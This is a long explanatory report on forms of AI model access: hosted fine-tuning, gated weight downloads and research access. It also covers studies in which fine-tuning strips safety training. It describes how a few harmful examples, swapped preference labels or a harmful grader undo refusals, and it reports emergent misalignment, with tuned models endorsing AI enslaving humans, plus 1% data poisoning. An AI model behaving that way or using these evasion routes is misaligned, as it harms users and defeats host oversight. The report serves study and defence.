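# Fine-Tuning APIs, Gated Weight Downloads and Structured Research Access: AI Model Access Between Serving and Release

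## What lies between serving a model and releasing its weights?

The developer of an AI model can keep it on its own machines and answer requests over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude, or post the model's files for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. Three arrangements lie between these two. In hosted fine-tuning, customers retrain a model that stays on the developer's machines. In a gated download, the developer gives the files only to people who accept a licence, identify themselves or win approval. In structured research access, vetted researchers or evaluators get deeper access than the public has, under set conditions.

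Some rules impose duties or grant exemptions based on how widely a model is available, so it matters where each arrangement falls. The legislators and officials who wrote those rules were mostly thinking of the two extremes, a model kept on a company's servers and weights posted openly on the internet.

### Basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

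Inference means running a trained model. When someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter, the software combines the text with the weights in a long series of calculations to produce a translation. These calculations don't change the weights.

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A bank's customer-service software can use an inference API to send each question to a model and show the customer the reply. The model runs on the machines of another company, the host, and the bank never receives the weights.

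Fine-tuning changes how a model behaves by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that drafts follow the house style. Some methods change all the weights, while others keep them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that works only with its own base model. Adapters take up tens of megabytes, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, whereas Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes even at one byte per weight.

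Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to follow the developer's rules of conduct. This training changes the model's weights, so later fine-tuning can weaken its effect, sometimes by accident. Hosts often add filters outside the model that screen its inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with their own copy of the model can trivially switch these filters off.

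*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, lists three consequences of releasing a model's weights. People can customise the model in ways the developer did not plan. The developer can no longer see what they do with it and cannot take the weights back. Users can also run the model on their own or rented machines without sending data to the developer, which matters in healthcare and finance. NTIA counts weights as "widely available" once a developer has released them openly to the public, by download or by other means.

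### Release as a gradient

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets), offered a finer scale than the everyday split between open and closed models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) looked at generative systems from 2018 to 2022 and distinguished six levels of access. Only the developer can access a fully closed system. A staged release widens access in steps. Hosted access gives users a simple interface such as a chat page, while API access lets software send requests. Users can download the model itself if a system is downloadable, and a fully open system also makes everything else available, including the training data.

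Solaiman's scale separates a chat page from an API, which matters to researchers because an API gives them more room to test a model. But it puts customers who fine-tune a model on the same level as those who only query it, because Solaiman treats fine-tuning as a function that a host may add to an API. Staged release fits oddly among the six levels because it describes a timetable, without specifying what a user can do at each step. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

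Solaiman treats gating as a choice separate from the level of access. A developer can offer a hosted system, an API or a download either to the public or only to selected people, so the scheme has at least two dimensions. Solaiman calls the gating of downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", since approved users can pass files on, but still counts it as a barrier to sharing.

Later in 2023, Zoë Brammer of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, included gated download as a level on a single scale of access. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) numbers the levels from 0 to 6: fully closed, paper publication, query API, modular API, gated download, non-gated download and fully open. The modular API is a research channel that gives users more information about how the model works than a query API does, but the host prevents them from modifying or fine-tuning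 the model.

That condition means hosted fine-tuning fits none of the levels. Customers do more than query the model, which rules out Level 2, and Level 3 assumes that outsiders cannot fine-tune. From Level 4 upwards, users can download the weights. Hosted fine-tuning is like a query API in that the provider keeps the weights, but closer to a download in that customers can change the model's behaviour.

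Brammer also graded six kinds of risk at each level, with the help of a working group. The grade for malicious use rises from low-medium for a query API to medium for a modular API, medium-high for downloads, whether gated or not, and high for fully open models. Gating downloads lowers the grade by one step for another risk, a race among developers to cut corners. The grades are based on existing research, interviews, a survey and the working group's collective judgement, not on measurements of misuse at each level. Brammer describes the gradient as "necessarily reductive" because it leaves out factors such as the timing of a release.

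Solaiman returned to the subject in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which separates availability from access. Availability is whether a developer has released a component such as the weights, and access is whether people can use it in practice. The paper divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skills, the ability to fine-tune) and utility (languages, input length and similar qualities).

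A model with downloadable weights can be harder to use than one offered only as a paid service. Anyone can download DeepSeek v3, but Solaiman and colleagues put the price of the processors needed to run it at $256,000 or more. In early 2025, a paying customer could use GPT-4 for $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, though nobody outside OpenAI could download it. Smaller downloadable models are easier to run, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer.

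Solaiman and colleagues also compared four leading models of the time, two with open weights and two without, and recorded all four as open to fine-tuning. Their table of access variables doesn't show how much control users have over the fine-tuning. Anyone with a copy of DeepSeek v3 can train it in any way, unobserved, but a GPT-4 customer had to send training data to a host and use the methods the host offered.

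The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, returns to placing types of access on a single line. Fine-tuning over an API, which Brammer's line left out, has its own level above ordinary API access and below downloadable weights, on the side usually called closed. The report divides the open end by what else the developer publishes and whether the licence restricts use. It has no level for structured research access or for gated downloads, although Brammer's line included the latter.

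### Five properties in place of one line

Forms of access differ in several ways, so a single scale can't describe them fully. Five properties cover most of what later matters for safety and law: who holds the weights, who can alter them, whether the company sees how people use the model, whether it can withdraw access, and who it gives access to and whether they may pass the model on.

Users usually hold either all of a model's weights or none, but adapters let them hold only the part that fine-tuning adds. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a commercial training service, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the company's machines, using training code they write themselves, and download the result. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains that the download contains the adapter and its configuration but not the base model. Since the base model is open-weight, customers can get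 it elsewhere, combine it with the adapter, and run the two where the company can't monitor them. An adapter for a closed model would be useless away from its host because customers couldn't get the base model.

Someone who holds a copy of the weights can alter the model with any known method, while a customer using a fine-tuning API is limited to what the host permits. Fine-tuning through an API can still do harm. Casper and colleagues note that several of the tampering studies they cite used fine-tuning APIs.

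A host that runs the model can log and limit requests and block customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts this with open release, after which users fine-tune, merge and repost the model and nothing flows back to the developer. Safety tests of the original do not carry over to the altered versions. A host faces the same problem with every model its customers fine-tune, but it still has those models and can retest them.

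Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate withdrawing a model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. A host can also end a service. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned keep working until OpenAI retires the base model, on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

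Gated downloads allow a weaker kind of withdrawal. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the publisher of a gated model can reject a user at any time. The user then loses access to the repository but keeps any copies already downloaded.

Gated downloads also vary in whom they exclude. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Hugging Face users can often get access by agreeing to share their username and email address, though some models require more information or acceptance of specific terms. The NTIA mentions a much narrower case, in which the weights go to vetted researchers but not to the general public. A licence may forbid recipients to pass the weights on, but it is not a technical barrier. Inference customers can share a password or an output, but they have no model file to copy.

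The table applies these properties to six forms of access. "Company" means the host or, for downloads, the developer.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights? | Who can alter them? | Does the company see use? | Can the company withdraw access? | Who gets in, and can they pass the model on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference API | Company | Company | Yes | Yes | Customers the company accepts; no file to pass on |
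| Hosted fine-tuning | Company | Customers, within the company's limits | Yes, in training and in use | Yes, including models already tuned | Customers the company accepts; no file to pass on |
| Hosted fine-tuning with a downloadable result | Customer holds the adapter; the base model is available elsewhere | Customers, first through the service and later on their own | In training; not once the customer runs the result elsewhere | The service, yes; the downloaded adapter, no | Customers the company accepts; they can copy the adapter |
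| Gated download | Company and each approved user | Each approved user | Sees who downloads; not local use | Future downloads only | People who meet the gate's terms; a licence may forbid copying but cannot prevent it |
| Structured research access | Usually the company; sometimes the researcher too | Depends on the agreement | Usually | Usually; not for weights already handed over | Vetted researchers or evaluators; the agreement governs sharing |
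| Open download | Anyone | Anyone | No | No | Anyone; copies spread freely in practice |

The six forms of access can be ranked in a single order only if each gives outsiders at least as much as the one before it on every property. The two ends are easy to rank because an open download gives more than an inference API on every property. Hosted fine-tuning and gated downloads are harder to rank. A fine-tuning service can let any paying customer alter a model without holding its weights, while a gated download gives a limited group the weights and full freedom to alter them. The gated download lets each user do more, but hosted fine-tuning may well let more people alter the model.

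Research access and hosted fine-tuning also give users different kinds of access. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers retrain a model, though they may see no more of its workings than any other user. A researcher on Brammer's modular API can examine the model more closely than an ordinary customer but cannot retrain it.

How much access an arrangement gives also depends on its terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels for outside evaluators: black-box access, where the evaluator works only with inputs and outputs; white-box access, which opens up the model's internals; and grey-box access, which falls between them. White-box work can take place on the developer's machines. If the developer sends the weights out instead, the arrangement becomes a gated download for a handful of people. A gated download comes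 close to an open one when anyone who gives an email address can get the weights.

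## What does a fine-tuning customer control, and what does the host keep?

A fine-tuning customer decides what a model should learn. The host decides most of the rest, including which models and training methods to offer, whether the data and the tuned model pass its checks, and how long the tuned model stays in service. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but its documentation still gives the clearest account of how a fine-tuning job runs. Microsoft and Google run similar services.

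### One job from upload to output

Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer complaints into its own forty categories. It begins by writing examples that each pair a complaint with the right category. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a job needs at least 10 examples, and results tend to improve with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500.

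The customer puts the examples in a text file, one per line, and uploads it to OpenAI. On Google's service, the customer keeps the file in its own cloud storage, and the training job reads it from there. The customer alone decides what the examples contain, but the host can read all of them.

Before training starts, the host may screen the file. If Microsoft detects harmful content above a set severity, the job fails at no charge and the customer gets a message listing the categories detected, such as violence or self-harm. OpenAI's customers have complained of being told less. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe for two newer models after accepting it for GPT-3.5, even though OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of the entries. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that the host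 sets the test and doesn't have to explain it.

The customer then picks a base model and a training method from the host's list, and chooses a few settings, including the number of passes through the data and the size of each adjustment to the model. The host runs the training on its own machines. An example job in OpenAI's documentation made ten passes over a very small file and took about 15 minutes, while larger jobs take hours. During training, the customer can watch how well the model predicts the answers in the file, but never sees the weights. The host saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three.

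When training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on illegal acts. If more answers fail in any category than OpenAI allows, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft also tests each tuned model before a customer can deploy it.

Hosts need such tests because fine-tuning can weaken safety training, but the results are not always stable. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described repeating an earlier job with the same data and settings. The first model had passed OpenAI's tests, but the second failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. The problem may go beyond one faulty test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 checkpoints from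 two base models to examine whether safety scores hold steady when something trivial changes, such as the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training).

If the model passes, the customer receives a name for it but no file. An OpenAI name starts with "ft", followed by the base model, the customer's organisation, an optional label and a unique code. Google returns the address of a private endpoint, to which the customer's software sends requests. Microsoft customers must also deploy the model before using it. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that ordinary users in an organisation may train a model but only those with an owner's role may deploy it. Microsoft charges for each hour a model is deployed, even if it isn't used. It removes a deployment after 15 idle days but keeps the tuned model, which the customer can deploy again.

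From then on the company's software sends each complaint to the named model and gets back a category. Every request and reply passes through the host. OpenAI's main interface stores replies for 30 days by default. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI also runs safety checks on fine-tuned models, and a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

A host may not know which person sent a request, because many customers build products for their own users. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a partial remedy from November 2026. Customers can attach an anonymous identifier for each end user, so Google can trace a violation to one user without acting against the customer's whole project.

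### What training changes

The method in the example above is supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the right answers. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts those answers. Let x be a prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of the customer's answer, and θ the model's weights. For each token, the model gives a probability p that depends on θ, the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss for one example is

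L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and the software averages this over the examples. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. The loss therefore falls as the model becomes more confident in the customer's answers.

At each step, the software works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. This set of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

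θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate, η, sets how far each training step moves the weights, and hosts let customers scale it up or down. The loss measures error only on the examples in the training file. If these include no refusals, the loss does not rise when the model stops refusing harmful requests, which helps explain how harmless data can weaken safety training.

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory and leaves each customer with a full-sized copy. Microsoft and Thinking Machines use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, and Google asks its customers to choose an adapter size. Much of a language model consists of matrices, grids of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

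W becomes W + BA

For example, a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 holds 67.1 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, A and B. A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, so it compresses a list of 8,192 numbers to 16. B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, so it expands those 16 back to 8,192. Each contains 131,072 values, which makes 262,144 trained values in total. That is 0.39% of the number of weights in the original matrix, and doubling the rank doubles this share.

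At two bytes per value, this adapter takes up half a megabyte and the original matrix 134 megabytes. An adapter for a hundred such matrices would take up about 52 megabytes. Because W stays the same for everyone, a host can train and serve many customers' adapters on one copy of the base model.

The saving limits what training can change, since every correction has to pass through those 16 numbers. Companies differ on how much this matters. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says that full fine-tuning can produce higher quality, while LoRA costs less and needs less data. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. Both companies sell LoRA training, but only Google also sells full fine-tuning for open models.

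The formula also shows why an adapter is useless without its base model. Someone who has only B and A can calculate the correction BA, but not W or the inputs to the correction, which come from earlier layers of the base model. Adding the adapter to a different model doesn't help, because the matrices may have different dimensions, and even if they fit, the correction was learned for other weights. With an open-weight base, anyone who has the adapter can add BA to W once and save the result as a complete model.

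### Preferences and graders

Two other methods change what the customer supplies. In preference tuning, the customer gives the model pairs of replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, as Windows Report's *Azure AI just made GPT-4.1 fine-tuning faster and more accessible* describes. This suits qualities such as tone, which people often find easier to recognise than to write. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, has the loss

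L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Here Δ⁺ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred reply since tuning began, and Δ⁻ is the same change for the rejected reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls when Δ⁺ rises relative to Δ⁻.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores replies, and doesn't need to supply example answers. The model writes replies, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Formally, training adjusts the weights to raise the average of R(x, y), the grader's score for reply y to prompt x. For instance, a customer who wants working code can write a grader that runs each program and checks its output.

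Google's customers can write graders in Python or have a model do the scoring, and can test the graders on sample prompts before starting a job. Microsoft lets customers use GPT-4.1 models as graders (Microsoft, 2026). It has also offered a version of fine-tuning for GPT-5 in which the model practises using the customer's own software tools as it reasons.

The fine-tuning method affects what a host can screen in advance. A supervised file contains the behaviour the customer wants, so the host can read it before training. A preference file also contains it, but swapping which replies are marked as preferred would train the opposite behaviour from the same text. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the prompts may look ordinary while the grader rewards something harmful. The host must then inspect the grader, monitor replies during training or rely on tests of the finished model.

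### Tinker and downloadable results

Tinker gives customers more control over training than the services described so far. Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, launched it in October 2025. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reports that Tinker runs on the company's own clusters and began with open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. It now supports models with one billion to more than a trillion weights.

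On a closed service, the customer chooses from the settings the host offers, and the host's program runs the job. A Tinker customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, and the program makes calls to Thinking Machines' processors for the heavy calculation. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes these calls as building blocks. One call calculates the gradient from a batch of data and a loss function. A second uses the gradient to update the adapter, a third generates text from the current model, and others save and load the work.

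Supervised fine-tuning repeats the first two calls in a loop. Adding the third allows reinforcement learning, because the customer's program can then generate replies, score them and train on the scores. Customers can also write their own loss functions, including ones that no closed service offers. Thinking Machines handles the data in each call, but the program that decides what to reward or train on next runs on the customer's machine. A host like this therefore can't count on seeing a whole training file at the start.

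After training, the customer can download the adapter. Since the base models are open-weight, Tinker is closer to a supplier of computing power and software than to a gatekeeper. A customer it turned away could download the same base model and train it on rented machines, with more trouble and probably at greater cost. But customers can tune GPT-4.1 only through a company that hosts it, such as OpenAI or Microsoft. People writing rules that depend on who holds the weights have to specify which of these two arrangements they mean by "fine-tuning API".

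Thinking Machines has since released its own model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company posted the full weights on Hugging Face in July 2026 and that customers could tune the model on Tinker at once. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company describes Inkling as a good base for customisation. It doesn't present Inkling as the strongest model available.

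### What customers can tune in late 2026

At the start of 2024, hosted fine-tuning seemed likely to become a standard feature. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered it or had announced plans to. OpenAI has since moved away from hosted fine-tuning.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that customers had tuned models ranging from the older babbage-002 and davinci-002 through GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 nano and the reasoning model o4-mini. Customers could also tune GPT-4o and the larger GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI never offered self-serve tuning for the GPT-5 family. According to a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, only GPT-4.1 models were still available for supervised fine-tuning, and only o4-mini for reinforcement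 fine-tuning, when OpenAI announced the closure.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It barred new customers in May 2026, and on 2 July it barred organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January, so a version of either model tuned in the first days of January will have little more than a week of ordinary service. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

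OpenAI told developers it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because fewer uses required it. In the email, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI attributed this to newer models such as GPT-5.5, which follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, making prompt-based approaches "cheaper and faster". The quoted passages don't mention safety.

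Outside opinion partly supports this account. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant quoted by Sawers, says fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, says a few companies with specialist teams train models more than ever, while everyone else has stopped. Both work in businesses that help companies use models without retraining them, and Sawers wrote for another such business, Tessl.

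Breunig (2026) argues in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* that the large developers increasingly train their models for a handful of uses and for their own harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, which makes the models less general. If Breunig is right, customers with unusual needs are losing the means to adapt a model just as they need it more.

OpenAI's decision doesn't bind Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models under its own terms. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could keep training both models on Microsoft's platform. In May 2026, Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, which means customers need approval.

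Google has been expanding its fine-tuning service after a gap in support for newer models. One customer asked on a Google forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. The customer's product ran on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then due to shut down in June 2026, and there was no Gemini 3 model to move to. Google made tuning generally available for three smaller Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026. It added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, eleven weeks after releasing that model.

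There is less evidence on Anthropic and Amazon. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, but didn't say which versions. The models that Microsoft's customers can fine-tune include Mistral's small Ministral-3B.

The table sets out the four services whose own documentation describes the offer. Microsoft's list is undated.

| Host | Models open to tuning | Who can tune them | What the customer gets |
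|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | A private model name |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions; o4-mini; GPT-5; four open-weight models in preview | Azure subscribers; approved customers for GPT-5 | A hosted deployment |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash; open models such as Llama 3.1 | Google Cloud customers | A hosted endpoint for Gemini models |
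| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models, including Inkling | Tinker customers | A hosted model and a downloadable adapter |

None of these services lets the general public tune a leading closed model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026 but had not announced tuning for any of them in its release notes by 23 November. OpenAI has never opened GPT-6 or its GPT-5 predecessors to self-serve tuning. Approved customers can tune a GPT-5 model through Microsoft, but it dates from August 2025, and OpenAI is removing it from its own API on 11 December 2026. The available evidence doesn't show whether the public can tune a leading Claude model. The public can tune very large open-weight models, though, including some on Tinker with more than a trillion weights.

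In 2025, by contrast, a paying customer could tune GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, both close to the best models of their time. Now, customers who want a current frontier model to behave differently depend mostly on prompts or on versions the developer has altered for them. Google offers approved customers editions of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic similarly lets verified organisations use certain Claude models with some default restrictions on security work lifted. In both cases the developer decides which refusals to relax and for whom, and the customer does no training.

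## Does hosted fine-tuning remove safety training?

Hosted fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, in one case with only ten examples. A customer can also weaken them unintentionally by training on harmless data. Researchers demonstrated both on OpenAI's service in 2023, and hosts have since added checks. The harm depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing and whether the host notices.

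### The 2023 experiments

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. Two months later, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reported that ten harmful examples could undo most of the model's safety training for less than $0.20. Each example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. The researchers gave the same training to Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta.

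They then tested both models on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after training.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
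| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers that researchers use to make models more helpful. The "before" figures vary because each test used the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) paired with its training data.

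None of the test requests appeared in the harmful training examples, so the models had generalised from a handful of examples to hundreds of new requests. The ten-example run on Llama 2 updated the weights only five times.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less than harmful data did, even when the customer had no intention of weakening it. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. The customer's settings matter too. On Llama 2, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety was weaker after harmless training.

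Fine-tuning also removed most refusals from GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) worked with OpenAI to test the model before the public could fine-tune it. They trained it on 340 harmful examples, then gave it 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms. The tuned model complied with 56 of them (94.9%). The original complied with four, including low-risk requests for tax advice and for an email promoting payday loans.

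The researchers put the total cost at under $245, mostly for writing and checking the examples. They estimated the training cost, about $63, because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4. The 59 test requests came from the same pool as the training requests, so the result may be less general than it looks. But the fine-tuned model also complied with 10 of 16 harder requests that the researchers wrote separately, and with the other six after further conversation. The original GPT-4 kept refusing those six.

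GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are now obsolete, but work published in 2025 found the same weakness in later tunable models from several companies, despite the hosts' screening. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They also ran experiments on a range of open models and again found that harmless examples alone can weaken refusals. The success of an attack depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with its size.

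### Why so little data is enough

Stanford HAI concludes from the work of Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning removed the guardrails and revealed behaviour the model had already learned. Ten examples are too few to teach a model how to write malware. A model gets most of its knowledge from its first, much longer round of training on text, and later safety training teaches it when to withhold that knowledge.

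In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and Panda (2024) offer an explanation for why refusals are so fragile. They found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. A model that has begun with "Sorry" will go on to refuse, but if it begins with "Sure", it tends to continue as though it had never had safety training.

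In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens that the model considers least likely add the most to the loss. Suppose a safety-trained model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 after a harmful request. If a training example opens its answer with "Sure", that token adds 6.9 to the loss (−log 0.001), about ten times as much as a later token with a probability of 0.5. Training therefore acts most strongly on the opening of the answer, where the model would normally refuse, and a few examples can be enough to make it comply.

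Qi and Panda tested the idea by extending safety training beyond the opening tokens, which often made models more robust against common attacks. They also wrote a loss function for fine-tuning that limits how much the opening tokens can change, and safety training then lasted longer under attack. A host can impose such a loss function on every customer because it runs the training, but someone with their own copy of the weights can leave it out.

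It's less clear why harmless data has a similar effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse. They didn't test which is right. The first-token account is compatible with both explanations, since nearly every answer in a file of harmless examples begins by complying.

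### Bad behaviour without harmful requests

Fine-tuning can make a model unsafe even if it still refuses harmful requests. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a result first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

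The researchers then asked the tuned model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second model judged the answers. It unexpectedly gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and offered unsolicited illegal advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

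Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers suspect that the model picks up the intent implied by the answers. Giving someone flawed code without a warning suggests a malicious assistant, while giving it to a teacher who requested it does not.

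Models tuned on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests. Models tuned to comply with such requests did comply but, unlike the insecure-code models, did not become malicious in general. A host that checks only for refusals could therefore approve a model that volunteers dangerous advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in the reasoning model o3-mini after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

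The same researchers looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o, using a tool that separates the model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour.

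In their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on such advice makes that character more prominent, along with its other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and could raise misbehaviour to 62% or remove most of it by adjusting single features. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also causes misbehaviour by weakening the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

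How often this would happen to an ordinary customer is uncertain, because most of these experiments used text generated by another model. When Wang and colleagues trained on human-written text, they saw broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause it either. But instructions and answers generated from the same documents did, and that is the format fine-tuning customers upload.

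The amount of bad data also matters. In tests by Wang and colleagues, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health examples were wrong, or 75% of the code examples. A company would have to be quite careless to reach those levels by accident. For customers who mean no harm, the loss of refusals after ordinary training looks like the more common danger, since it can happen without any bad examples.

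### What the host can catch

**Screening the data.** Hosts can look for harmful examples before training starts, but how many they find depends greatly on the tool. Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through three ordinary moderation tools, which flagged 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. OpenAI's check on uploaded files stopped none of them at the time. OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts after Zhan and colleagues reported their results, but the researchers' training examples still got through.

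Better screening would not have helped with Alpaca, which contains nothing harmful. Small amounts of bad data are also easy to miss in a large file. *CANARY* (2026), which proposes a way to detect contaminated fine-tuning, notes that bad data making up 1% of a file can be enough to plant hidden misbehaviour.

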